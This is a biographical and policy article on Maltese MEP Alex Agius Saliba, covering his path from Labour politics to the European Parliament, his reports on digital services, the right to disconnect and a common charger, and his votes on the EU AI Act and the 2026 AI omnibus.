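# Alex Agius Saliba: career, European Parliament work and views on digital and AI regulation

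## From law and Labour politics in Malta to the European Parliament

Alex Agius Saliba (born 31 January 1988) is a lawyer and politician from Malta's governing centre-left Labour Party (Partit Laburista). He has been a member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2019 and a vice-president of its centre-left group, the Socialists and Democrats, since December 2021. In September 2024 he became a deputy leader of Labour, responsible for party affairs. The party's statute requires its delegates to vote on the leadership again after each general election, and 91.6% of them backed him in July 2026, according to party media figures in The Malta Independent's *Ian Borg gets higher rate of approval than Abela* (2026).

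Agius Saliba's work in the Parliament has centred on online platforms, consumer rights and working time. Little in his earlier career suggested he would focus on these issues. He spent his twenties in Labour's organisations and then in the offices of Labour ministers.

### Student politics, a newsroom and the ministries

Agius Saliba went to primary school in Tarxien, in south-east Malta, and then to St Augustine's College. He studied law at the University of Malta, where he received a doctorate in law in 2013. That degree was then the normal professional qualification for a Maltese advocate, so his title "Dr" does not indicate a research career. He went on to start a master's in European law, which he was still working on when he first ran for the European Parliament. It is unclear whether he finished it. *Alex Agius Saliba*, a biography from his first term on a website of TU Wien, Vienna's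 technical university, describes him as being in the final phase of the specialisation.

He entered politics at 17 through Pulse, a social democratic student organisation. He was probably its Secretary General, though some online summaries call him its president. TU Wien lists him as Secretary General, as do MaltaToday (2019), in a sponsored profile from his first campaign, and *Alex Agius Saliba*, on the site of Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. The last two share whole sentences, so they are hardly independent, but a sponsored campaign profile is close to his own account. The confusion may have started because he was secretary general and then president of Labour's youth forum, the Forum Żgħażagħ Laburisti, between 2008 and 2017.

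He also sat on Labour's national executive for much of the same period. By the 2019 campaign he had served on it for ten years, and in its 2018 election he won more delegates' votes than any other candidate. Labour's delegates also vote on the party's deputy leaders, so he had support among them well before he ran for deputy leader.

From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the newsroom of ONE, Labour's media house. Both of Malta's large parties own broadcasters, and a job at ONE combines journalism with party work. Labour returned to government in March 2013, the year he graduated, and he became a legal adviser in the ministries. He worked for Helena Dalli, whose ministry covered consumer affairs and civil liberties and who later became Malta's European Commissioner. He also worked for Ian Borg, now deputy prime minister and Labour's other deputy leader, and for Stefan Buontempo, a parliamentary secretary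 (a junior minister). In 2017 he became head of what his biographies call the European Union Secretariat. They do not describe his work there or identify which part of government it belonged to. He stepped down in 2018 to stand for election.

His known legal work is advising ministers. None of these biographies mentions a law firm, a client or a court case. He could have taken private work on the side, but his path from newsroom to ministry to secretariat left no obvious period when he could have practised full-time. "Lawyer" therefore describes his training and government work better than a career in private practice.

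### The 2019 election

In his campaign profile, which MaltaToday also published online as *Alex Agius Saliba*, he named four priorities: social policy, especially for disabled people; youth; hunting and trapping; and migration. He promised Maltese hunters and trappers that he would be their voice in the Parliament. On migration, he wanted clear rules on where rescued people should disembark and more than financial help from other EU countries. He opposed an EU army, citing Malta's constitutional neutrality, and a common corporate tax, because small and remote countries use tax to attract investment. He did not mention platforms or consumer law, and came closest to digital policy in a line about preparing the future workforce for "the digital age".

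Malta elects its six MEPs from the whole country as one constituency, by the single transferable vote. Voters do not choose a party list. They write 1 beside their favourite candidate, 2 beside the next, and carry on for as many names as they like, across party lines if they wish. A candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, is sure of a seat:

quota = (valid votes ÷ (seats + 1), rounded down) + 1

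With six seats, the quota is just over one-seventh of the valid votes, the smallest number that six candidates can all reach but seven cannot. If a candidate has more votes than the quota, officials pass the surplus to the next candidates on those voters' ballot papers. When no surplus is left, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer those papers too. They repeat this until all six seats are filled.

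About 260,000 people cast valid votes in May 2019, which put the quota a little above 37,000. Agius Saliba won 35,823 first preferences, fewer than 1,500 votes short of the quota, so he needed only a small share of other candidates' transfers. His Labour colleague Miriam Dalli won 63,438 first preferences, which gave her a surplus of about 26,000. The Malta Independent (2024) cited her total when he narrowly beat it five years later. Labour won four of the six seats, one more than before, and the opposition Nationalist Party won two.

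Because parties do not rank their candidates, those from the same party compete with each other for first preferences, and a small advantage on the ballot paper can matter. The ballot lists each party's candidates alphabetically by surname, and some voters number them from the top down, a habit known as donkey voting. Agius Saliba was Alex Saliba until he married in 2018, when he added the surname Agius and put it first, which moved him from the lower end of Labour's names to the top. He said that donkey voting helps candidates whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and added, "I'd be lying if I said I didn't take this into consideration." Nobody can tell how many votes the change brought him, but Dalli was listed below him and got about 27,600 more votes, so the order of names did not settle the contest.

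### How the Parliament makes law

Malta has six of the Parliament's 720 seats, and a Maltese MEP who wants to shape a law has to work through a political group and a committee. MEPs sit in political groups rather than by country. A group needs at least 23 members from at least a quarter of the EU's countries, and the Socialists and Democrats are the second largest group. The groups divide up committee seats, speaking time and, most importantly, the drafting of reports.

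An ordinary EU law starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, which brings together ministers from the national governments, can each amend the proposal, and both must adopt the same text for it to become law. In the Parliament, one committee normally leads the work.

1. The groups on the committee bargain over who gets the file. The winning group names a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's changes. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file for it.
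2. Other MEPs table amendments. The rapporteur and the shadows meet, trade and merge these into compromises that a majority can accept.
3. The committee votes, and then the full Parliament approves the result or the mandate to negotiate on it.
4. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team in talks with the Council and the Commission, with the shadows at the table. If they strike a deal, both the Parliament and the Council vote on it.

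Committees less involved in the subject can send the lead committee an opinion, and each opinion has its own rapporteur and shadows. A rapporteur has power over the wording and the pace, but needs other groups' support to win the vote. A shadow's influence is proportional to the votes their group can bring.

Parltrack's *Alex AGIUS SALIBA*, a page on a site that republishes the Parliament's own data, lists him as rapporteur on five reports in his first term. One, on a common charger for electronic devices, dealt with a bill. Two were legislative initiative reports, on digital services and on the right to disconnect from work. Reports of this kind ask the Commission to propose a law. They need the votes of a majority of all MEPs, and the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. The other two, from the Petitions Committee, were own-initiative reports, which only state the Parliament's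 view. He was also shadow rapporteur on four reports and 17 opinions.

The same data list 3,062 amendments under his name over those five years. That number needs careful reading because MEPs from one group usually sign amendments together, and he shared more than half of his with a single colleague, Marc Angel of Luxembourg. MEPs can also put written questions to the Commission, which are not binding but require a reply. The European Parliament's *Alex AGIUS SALIBA* lists one of his from 4 March 2026 about the privacy risks of Meta's smart glasses and the company's AI training.

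### First assignments and committee seats

In September 2019 The Malta Independent published a Labour statement on the first jobs Agius Saliba's group in the European Parliament had given him. For the Employment Committee, he would check how EU agencies for training, working conditions and workplace safety had spent their budgets, a routine task for a new member. On the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, he took charge of public procurement for the group and became standing rapporteur for the Radio Equipment Directive, which sets requirements for phones, televisions and wi-fi equipment. He said at once that he would use that post to press for a common charger. On the Petitions Committee, which handles complaints and requests from the public, he became the group's contact for cases on disability, employment and social affairs.

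Agius Saliba took up two of his campaign themes early in his time in Parliament. He addressed disability through his work on petitions, and hunting as vice-president of the Biodiversity, Hunting, Countryside Intergroup, an informal cross-party group of MEPs with no role in passing laws. His digital work grew out of his seat on the Internal Market Committee.

Maltese police have since opened an investigation into a contract from his first term. MEPs can use public money to hire outside services, and for contracts above €60,000 they must ask at least three providers for quotations. In 2020 his office chose a marketing company from three candidates. On 19 September 2026 Illum's *Agius Saliba interrogat f'investigazzjoni dwar allegati irregolaritajiet f'kuntratt tal-uffiċċju tiegħu* reported that the police had questioned him, and that investigators were examining whether some of the competing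 quotations came from the same source. The article mentioned no charge. Agius Saliba denied any wrongdoing, said the company had delivered every service in the contract, and called the investigation a political frame-up. He alleged that the anonymous complaint behind it had come from the office of the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, a Maltese Nationalist. Her spokesman called this absolutely untrue.

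MEPs sit on committees as full members or substitutes. Substitutes can attend, speak and draft reports, but they vote only in place of an absent full member from their group. Short biographies tend not to distinguish between the two. When Agius Saliba joined the Industry, Research and Energy Committee, The Malta Independent's *Labour MEP Alex Agius Saliba chosen to form part of the Industry* (2022) did not specify which kind of seat he had; according to Parltrack, he was a substitute. He was also a substitute on the Employment committee when he wrote the right-to-disconnect report.

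| Committee | First term (to 15 July 2024) | Second term (from 19 July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Market and Consumer Protection | Full member from 2 July 2019 | Full member |
| Petitions | Full member from 2 July 2019; vice-chair from 26 January 2022 | Substitute |
| Employment and Social Affairs | Substitute from 2 July 2019 | Substitute |
| Industry, Research and Energy | Substitute from 8 March 2022 | No seat |
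| Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs | No seat | Substitute |
| Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age | Substitute, 14 September 2020 to 23 March 2022 | No longer in existence |

The special committee was a temporary body that studied AI and handled no legislation. Civil Liberties, which he joined after his re-election in 2024, covers data protection and policing, among other areas. S&D Group's *AGIUS SALIBA Alex* lists the same four seats for the current term, and MP of the Week's *Alex AGIUS SALIBA* (2026), a page on an independent site that tracks MEPs' declared meetings, still listed him on all four in June 2026. Of these, he has a vote of his own only on Internal Market, which is also the only committee where he has been a full member throughout both terms.

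## Online platforms, chargers and working time: the reports he led

Agius Saliba's best-known reports from his first term covered digital services, the right to disconnect from work and a common charger. The charger bill became law in 2022. Several of his demands on digital services reappeared in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms and marketplaces, but another MEP led Parliament's work on that law. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had still not proposed a law on the right to disconnect.

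### The 2020 report on digital services

In 2020, the EU's basic rules for online services, the e-Commerce Directive, were 20 years old. Under them, a company that hosted other people's content was not liable for it as long as it did not know the content was illegal and acted quickly once it found out. The Commission had already promised to update these rules, and Agius Saliba wrote the Internal Market Committee's report to try to shape the new law. The Legal Affairs and Civil Liberties committees prepared their own reports.

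His guiding principle was that "what is illegal offline is also illegal online". If safety law bans a toy from shops, for example, an online marketplace should not offer it either. The principle created no new offences. He wanted breaches of product safety and consumer law to count as illegal content, with a binding procedure for users to report it. Disinformation and other harmful but lawful material would remain online, and MEPs proposed to address it through transparency and media education. Courts would make the final decision on what was illegal.

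Agius Saliba was stricter about goods than about speech. After the plenary vote, he said that platforms "should not be deciding what we can say and read online", as quoted in Malta Business Weekly's *Overwhelming support in EP for MEP Alex Agius Saliba report*. He wanted much more intervention in online shopping, where the pandemic had brought a wave of fake medical equipment. Marketplaces would have to check who their traders were and tell buyers when they removed an unsafe product, according to the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *MEPs spell out their priorities for the Digital Services Act*.

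He argued that services funded by adverts have an incentive to keep people on screen for as long as possible. He proposed that companies should need users to opt in before using data on their behaviour to target adverts. Users would also be able to see the marketing profile a company held on them. The Legal Affairs Committee went further and asked the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising.

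The rules would also cover companies based outside the EU if they served people inside it. Without this, a foreign marketplace could avoid duties that its European competitors had to meet. In the plenary debate of 19 October 2020, Agius Saliba named Amazon and Alibaba as targets of the chapter on marketplaces (European Parliament, *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine*, 2020, Estonian-language edition of the record). He also asked for a separate law to stop the largest platforms from shutting out smaller rivals, which the EU later passed as the Digital Markets Act. Shorter passages dealt with AI, including a consumer's right to know when a service uses it.

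The report met little resistance in the Parliament. The committee adopted it on 28 September by 39 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Part of European Parliament lays foundations for future Digital Services Act*). The full Parliament adopted it on 20 October by 571 votes to 26, with 94 abstentions (European Parliament summary, *Digital Services Act*).

Agius Saliba disagreed more sharply with groups outside the Parliament. EDiMA, a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook, wanted legal protection for platforms that look for illegal content on their own initiative. It argued that a platform that searches may learn of illegal content and become liable for it, which gives platforms a reason not to search. Agius Saliba opposed these "good Samaritan" rules in an amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Alex AGIUS SALIBA related to 2020/2018(INL)*. He thought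 they would encourage platforms to judge what was allowed and make it harder to hold them to account. The final Act is closer to the industry's position, since a platform does not lose its protection merely because it searches in good faith.

Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) worried instead that if a user's complaint could make a platform liable, the platform might delete lawful posts to be safe. Agius Saliba's committee tried to prevent this by specifying that complaints would not automatically create liability. The Act gives less protection, because a complaint counts as knowledge of illegal content if a careful provider could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. EDRi also campaigned against advertising based on tracking, but the Act fell short of both its demands and Agius Saliba's. It bans targeting based on profiling of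 children, or on sensitive data such as religion or health, but has no general opt-in rule for adults.

### From his report to the Digital Services Act

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of Agius Saliba's group, was the rapporteur for the Digital Services Act, though some accounts wrongly give him that role. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, eight weeks after the vote on his report. MEPs adopted her text in January 2022 by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose’s report on ‘DSA’ proposal*. The mistake is understandable because their reports had similar names and she used the same line as he did about what is illegal offline.

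Agius Saliba's report called for online marketplaces to check the identity of their traders. He named this "know your business customer", after the checks that banks run on their clients. If a marketplace knows only a username, a seller of dangerous goods can be hard to trace, and the buyer has nobody to pursue. European Parliament's *Compromise AMs on the Draft Report on Digital Services Act* (2020) shows that committee negotiations turned his strict amendment into a more practical check against EU databases. The Digital Services Act includes a version of the requirement in Article 30.

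| | His amendment | Draft compromise, July 2020 | Article 30 of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Hosting providers | Hosting providers | Online marketplaces, except small firms |
| What the trader provides | Company number or equivalent and, if necessary, the verified identity of the ultimate owner | VAT or customs registration number, or proof of identity if exempt | Contact details, identity document, payment account, any trade register number, and a promise to sell only lawful goods and services |
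| How the provider checks | Verifies the trader's identity | Compares the details with EU databases | Makes "best efforts", using free official databases or documents from the trader |
| What happens if the check fails | No service if the identity is false | No service if details are incomplete, or if authorities have reported them as false | No access without the details; suspension if the trader does not correct errors |

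The Act covers fewer companies than he wanted. A web host that rents space to a fraudulent shop has no duty under Article 30, because it does not run a marketplace. The Act also omits the requirement to identify a company's ultimate owner, which may make it easier for a banned seller to return under a new company name. But it requires more documents from traders than the draft compromise did, and marketplaces must show buyers the trader's name and contact details. A related article requires marketplaces to warn people who bought an illegal product in the previous six months, much as his committee had asked.

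His influence on this is hard to judge. The Commission's first draft already contained checks on traders, and brand owners and copyright holders had also campaigned for them. A large majority backed the idea in his report just before the Commission published its proposal. That support probably made the checks harder to remove later.

The Act has applied in full since February 2024. National authorities supervise most platforms. The Commission supervises those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In March 2024 it opened a case against the marketplace AliExpress, partly over its checks on traders. In June 2025 it made AliExpress's promises on those checks legally binding, but provisionally found that the company was still not doing enough against illegal products. It reached a similar provisional finding against Temu the next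 month. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over its verification badges, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data. The trader rules have therefore had some effect on the large marketplaces, but more through slow negotiation than penalties.

### The right to disconnect

Agius Saliba's report on working time went through the Employment Committee. He proposed that workers be free to ignore calls, emails and messages outside working hours, including during leave, and that employers be barred from dismissing or otherwise punishing them for it. A draft directive attached to the report would have required employers to keep an objective record of hours worked. He told MaltaToday (*MEPs approve 'right to disconnect' directive pushed by Alex Agius Saliba*, 2021) that French and Belgian rules covered only companies with more than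 50 employees, whereas his would protect everyone.

His case drew on the shift to home working during the pandemic. Research by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, found that regular home workers were more than twice as likely as people on their employer's premises to work over 48 hours a week. Almost 30% of home workers said they worked in their free time every day or several times a week, against less than 5% of office workers. The European Parliament cited these figures in *‘Right to disconnect’ should be an EU-wide fundamental right, MEPs say*. They don't establish that home working caused the difference, since people with heavy workloads may also be more likely to have jobs they can do from home.

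According to the same press release, he was the rapporteur, and the plenary vote on 21 January 2021 was 472 for and 126 against, with 83 abstentions. The Employment Committee had been more divided in December 2020, voting 31 for and 6 against, with 18 abstentions, according to Agence Europe.

Employers mainly object that the right to disconnect already exists. EU law limits the average working week to 48 hours and guarantees 11 hours of rest a day, so off-duty workers don't have to reply. In its response to a later Commission consultation, BusinessEurope (2025), the main European employers' federation, argued that the problem was poor application of existing laws. It saw too little evidence of an "always-on" culture to justify a new law, and warned that extra rules could lead employers to offer less telework. It gave the example of a parent who picks up a child from school during office hours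 and chooses to finish work in the evening. It also said that companies that run continuous services or work across time zones need room for their own arrangements.

The example of the parent is weaker than it looks, because a right to ignore messages does not stop anyone from working in the evening by choice. The point about existing law is stronger, because limits on hours do protect rest. But they do not directly protect an employee whose manager resents an unanswered message, and Agius Saliba's proposal would have added that protection. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this protection needs a new EU law or better enforcement by national inspectors.

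#### The three-year delay

Shortly before the plenary vote, Agius Saliba angered the trade unions that supported his report by tabling an amendment to delay legislation. European unions and employers had signed an agreement on digital technology at work in June 2020, and their members had three years to put it into practice. The amendment asked the Commission to wait until that period was over before proposing a law. Agence Europe's *Directive on right to disconnect, a last-minute amendment* reported that the unions wrote to every MEP asking them to reject it.

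In its letter *Right to disconnect*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued that the EU treaties allow the Commission to propose a law even when unions and employers have their own agreement. It said this agreement included some provisions on connecting and disconnecting but did not establish a right to disconnect. It also objected that workers would have to wait three years for a proposal, and then longer for governments to negotiate it and put it into national law. The amendment passed anyway, as Agence Europe's *Right to disconnect, European Parliament calls for a directive* reported, and the ETUC asked the Commission to ignore it.

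Agius Saliba may have offered the amendment's delay to win over the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament. HowTheyVote.eu's *The right to disconnect* lists 171 EPP members in favour of the report. Without them it would have had 301 votes, about 50 short of the majority of all MEPs that such a report needs. The vote record doesn't show how those members would have voted without the delay.

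#### Where the proposal stands

After the vote, he said in Lovin Malta's *MEPs Overwhelmingly Vote In Favour Of Alex Agius Saliba’s Right To Disconnect* that the Commission "will not be able to ignore our call any longer". The Commission responded slowly, first inviting unions and employers to find a solution themselves. In June 2022 they agreed to negotiate a binding deal on telework, but the talks collapsed in November 2023. The unions said that BusinessEurope and SMEunited, which represents smaller firms, had refused to propose any text, according to the European Parliament's *The right to disconnect*. The Commission began a formal consultation in April 2024 and a second round in July 2025. By then the three years in his amendment had long passed, so the amendment explains only part of the delay.

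The right to disconnect has since become linked to a wider Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission included it in its first consultation on that law, but not among the five priorities in *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, expects the results of the separate consultation on disconnecting to feed into the Act, so the law may still cover it. The Parliament has also backed a report by Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian Socialist, that again called for measures to help workers switch off (Erne, *Burnout*, 2026).

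The Commission is due to publish the Quality Jobs Act on 15 December 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Even if the text includes a right to disconnect, the Parliament and the Council must still agree on it, and national governments will then need time to write it into law.

### The common charger

The common charger law is the clearest example of a law that Agius Saliba helped to write. In 2009, before he entered the Parliament, the Commission persuaded phone makers to reduce the number of charger types voluntarily, and the number fell from about 30 to three. Apple kept its own Lightning connector, and MEPs continued to ask for a binding rule. Agius Saliba took up the demand in 2019. The Commission proposed a law in September 2021, and he became its rapporteur.

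The law requires a USB-C port on portable devices that charge by cable. The Commission's proposal covered phones, tablets, cameras, headphones, handheld game consoles and portable speakers. The Parliament's team negotiated the addition of laptops, e-readers, earbuds, keyboards, mice and navigation devices. Buyers must also be able to choose a device without a new charger. The Parliament approved the deal on 4 October 2022 by 602 votes to 13, with 8 abstentions. The rules have applied to phones and most other devices since 28 December 2024, and to laptops since 28 April 2026.

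Supporters argued that a common charger would save money and reduce waste. The Commission estimated that consumers would save up to €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, and that the EU would produce about 980 tonnes less electronic waste. Both gains are small. The savings come to less than €1 per person a year, and the waste reduction is about 9% of the 11,000 tonnes that the Commission attributed to chargers. Convenience may be the better argument, since 38% of consumers in the Commission's research had at some point been unable to charge a phone because the available chargers did not fit.

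Apple objected that a law imposing one connector "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it". Manufacturers that must use USB-C have little reason to develop a better connector, because they could not sell it in Europe. Apple also warned that the change would itself create waste by making existing Lightning cables and accessories useless. A study it commissioned from Copenhagen Economics put the cost to consumers at €1.5 billion or more and the environmental benefits at €13 million.

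The predicted waste would occur once, while the savings recur every year. Apple was also already using USB-C on its laptops and several iPads, and it moved the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. The innovation argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe a connector that a company decided not to develop. The law lets the Commission update the technical standard, which reduces the risk of keeping an outdated port. But a company with a better design would have to convince regulators and its competitors before it could replace USB-C in Europe.

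Agius Saliba's work on these subjects brought him some recognition in Brussels. Politico included him in its 2020 list of MEPs to watch, before the votes on the right to disconnect and the charger law. The Parliament Magazine recognised him at its MEP Awards in 2024, at the end of the term in which he led all three reports.

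## His role in the Socialists and Democrats and his position on AI rules

As a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, Agius Saliba oversees the group's digital policy. He voted for both of the EU's main AI laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the AI omnibus, which amended it in 2026, but other MEPs led the Parliament's work on them. His vote for the omnibus is hard to reconcile with a letter he had signed seven months earlier, in which his group opposed any delay to the AI Act.

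### What a group vice-president does

The Socialists and Democrats elected Agius Saliba to their Bureau, or leadership team, two and a half years after he entered the Parliament. He received 85% of the votes, according to The Malta Independent. MaltaToday's *MEP Alex Agius Saliba elected S&D vice president* reported that he became one of nine vice-presidents under the group's leader, Spanish MEP Iratxe García. He won a second term as vice-president in June 2024, nearly three weeks after his re-election to the Parliament.

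In April 2022 The Malta Independent described Agius Saliba as in charge of "innovation, AI, and strong digital Europe for all". The S&D Group later listed his responsibilities as communication and campaigns, together with the digital agenda, which includes AI.

The Bureau coordinates the group's political work, and each vice-president follows a policy area across committees, according to MaltaToday's *Alex Agius Saliba re-elected S&D vice-president*. This is useful for AI legislation because a single bill can affect consumer law, policing and industry. A vice-president can press colleagues on different committees to take the same position and present it in public. But the office gives him no power over the text of a bill, which remains the responsibility of the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. He also cannot dictate how colleagues vote, since MEPs are free to ignore the group's recommended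 position, though most follow it.

Agius Saliba was not a rapporteur for the AI Act, nor a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur for the later AI omnibus. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian from Agius Saliba's group, was rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was rapporteur for Civil Liberties. The same committees led on the omnibus and chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, as rapporteurs. *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, by Stieffatre for Agence Europe, lists Benifei and the Bulgarian Kristian Vigenin as the Socialists' shadow rapporteurs on the omnibus.

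Some descriptions of Agius Saliba do not make this division of labour clear. The *Speaker profile* published by the European Internet Forum, a Brussels discussion forum to which he belongs, credits his work with making the group a driving force behind the AI Act and the EU's platform laws. The group deserves some of that credit, because Benifei and Christel Schaldemose led the work on two of those laws. The profile also says that he chairs the group's Digital Working Group and coordinates digital communication strategy there, which sounds closer to publicity than to lawmaking.

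### Support for the AI Act

In his 2020 report on digital services, Agius Saliba treated AI mainly as a consumer issue. The report called for a right to know when a service uses AI and a way for people to have mistakes in automated decisions checked and corrected. It also called for safeguards against discrimination by algorithms.

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, goes much further. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable people. Companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applications, must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

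Agius Saliba voted for the Act in committee on 11 May 2023, when it passed by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) also list Kokalari, the future rapporteur on the omnibus, among the seven who opposed it. He voted for it again in the final plenary vote on 13 March 2024, when it passed by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 129 members of his group voting for the Act, none against and one abstaining, so the vote reveals little about his personal views.

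At a public discussion in Malta three weeks before the final vote, he said the Act had for the first time reduced the great risks of AI, according to The Malta Independent's *AI risks contained via EP act, MEP says* (2024). He said it introduced "big safeguards" where AI threatened individuals, democracies and European values, and that other countries, including the US, wanted to replicate it.

He claimed too early that the Act had reduced risks. Parliament had not yet given final approval, and the first bans did not apply until February 2025. The main duties on high-risk systems still do not apply in December 2026, partly because of the omnibus he later supported. The US comparison also looks weaker now, as Congress has passed no comparable law. At the same event he named AI regulation and the common charger as causes he had pushed. He led work on the charger law, but on AI he was a supportive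 member of one of the two lead committees.

### The letter of November 2025

In autumn 2025 the Commission was preparing the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. One bill would amend the AI Act, and another would change the rules on data, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A draft leaked, and Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms* reported that the Socialists and Democrats responded by writing to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology.

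Agius Saliba is listed first among the six signatories of the S&D Group's letter *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), which he signed on 11 November as "Vice-President for Digital Agenda". The other signatories include Benifei, Schaldemose and Birgit Sippel, who coordinates the group's work on the Civil Liberties Committee. The letter states his position on AI rules in detail, although nobody outside the group can tell which parts he wrote. That month he also warned that the omnibus could "recklessly undermine" EU digital law.

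The signatories accepted that the EU could remove overlaps and unjustified burdens, but they objected that the Commission wanted to change the AI Act before it was fully in force and without a fact-based assessment. They opposed "any delay", arguing that it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act addresses. They asked the Commission to finish the technical standards and guidance instead.

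The group's red line was Article 27 of the Act, which requires public bodies and some private users, such as banks that assess credit, to examine how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The group also opposed changes to the Act's definitions and its list of high-risk uses, and worried that companies would have to register fewer details about their systems.

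Another concern in the letter was the Commission's plan to let more companies process sensitive personal data to correct bias in AI. A strict ban on using such data protects privacy but can make discrimination harder to detect. For example, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority.

The letter dealt with data protection at greater length than AI. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and political opinions. The signatories warned that the leaked draft would limit this protection to information that reveals such facts directly. A company that inferred an illness from someone's purchases could then use that inference to train AI without consent, citing a "legitimate interest". The group doubted that such changes were compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

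Agius Saliba and other MEPs made a related complaint in a March 2026 question on Meta's smart glasses. *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses* (Zingaretti, Al-Sahlani and colleagues, 2026) was a response to Swedish newspaper reports. MEPs from at least four groups signed it, and his name is near the end of the list, so he probably did not initiate it. Their concerns included consent and the transfer of personal data to Kenya, whose privacy protections the EU has not formally recognised as adequate. They also wanted the Commission to examine whether the omnibus could weaken privacy, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*.

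Most of these privacy objections concern the data bill, on which the Estonian Socialist Marina Kaljurand is a rapporteur. The Parliament handled that bill separately, so its 2026 votes on the AI omnibus did not settle those objections.

### The arguments over the AI omnibus

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. It argued that neither companies nor governments were ready for the rules on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act sets broad requirements, for example that a system be suitably accurate, and relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows these standards. Without them, each company has to work out for itself how to meet the requirements.

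The standards were late. Many governments were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act, as Niestadt (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for MEPs. Hanane Taidi, director general of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, told Euronews that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Until those countries named authorities, certifiers could not get the official status they needed to assess AI systems.

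The Commission therefore proposed to delay the rules by up to 16 months. According to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026), they would start to apply once the Commission had confirmed that the standards and other tools were available. It also wanted to extend some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which are larger companies with fewer than 750 employees.

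Industry groups welcomed a delay but also wanted other changes to the Act. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) that the Act's design was also at fault. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices already have to show that their products are safe under other EU laws, and the AI Act could make them go through overlapping checks. The association asked lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and take more time over the other changes. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted to raise the amount of training computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".

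Civil society groups thought the Commission should have left the Act alone. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *AI Omnibus deal* that the omnibus delayed important protections, weakened transparency and set a dangerous precedent for other digital laws. It wanted the EU to support the Act with guidance, money and enforcement. Amnesty International, Access Now and others joined EDRi in calling for the omnibus to be rejected (Amnesty International, *EU*). Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, gave Euronews the example of a person refused a loan because of a biased AI model, without knowing that a model was involved. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the proposal deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of Big Tech.

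The case for keeping the original date was stronger in November 2025, when the Commission and governments still had almost nine months to finish preparing, than in June 2026. By June, rejecting the omnibus would have brought the high-risk rules into effect within weeks, with key standards still missing. But the argument about precedent does not depend on the date. If companies learn that the EU postpones rules when its own preparations run late, those that prepared on time have paid for compliance earlier than they needed to.

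### The votes and the final law

The two lead committees backed a delay to certain AI rules in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates to make the rules more predictable. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Kokalari stressed that AI needs to be easier for companies to use, while McNamara welcomed the new ban and a compromise that the centrist parties could accept.

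Agius Saliba and the four other Maltese MEPs who took part voted for this position in plenary on 26 March. It passed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) show that the people behind the November letter did not all vote alike. Schaldemose voted in favour and Sippel abstained. Estelle Ceulemans, who wrote the later report on switching off from work, was one of two group members who voted against.

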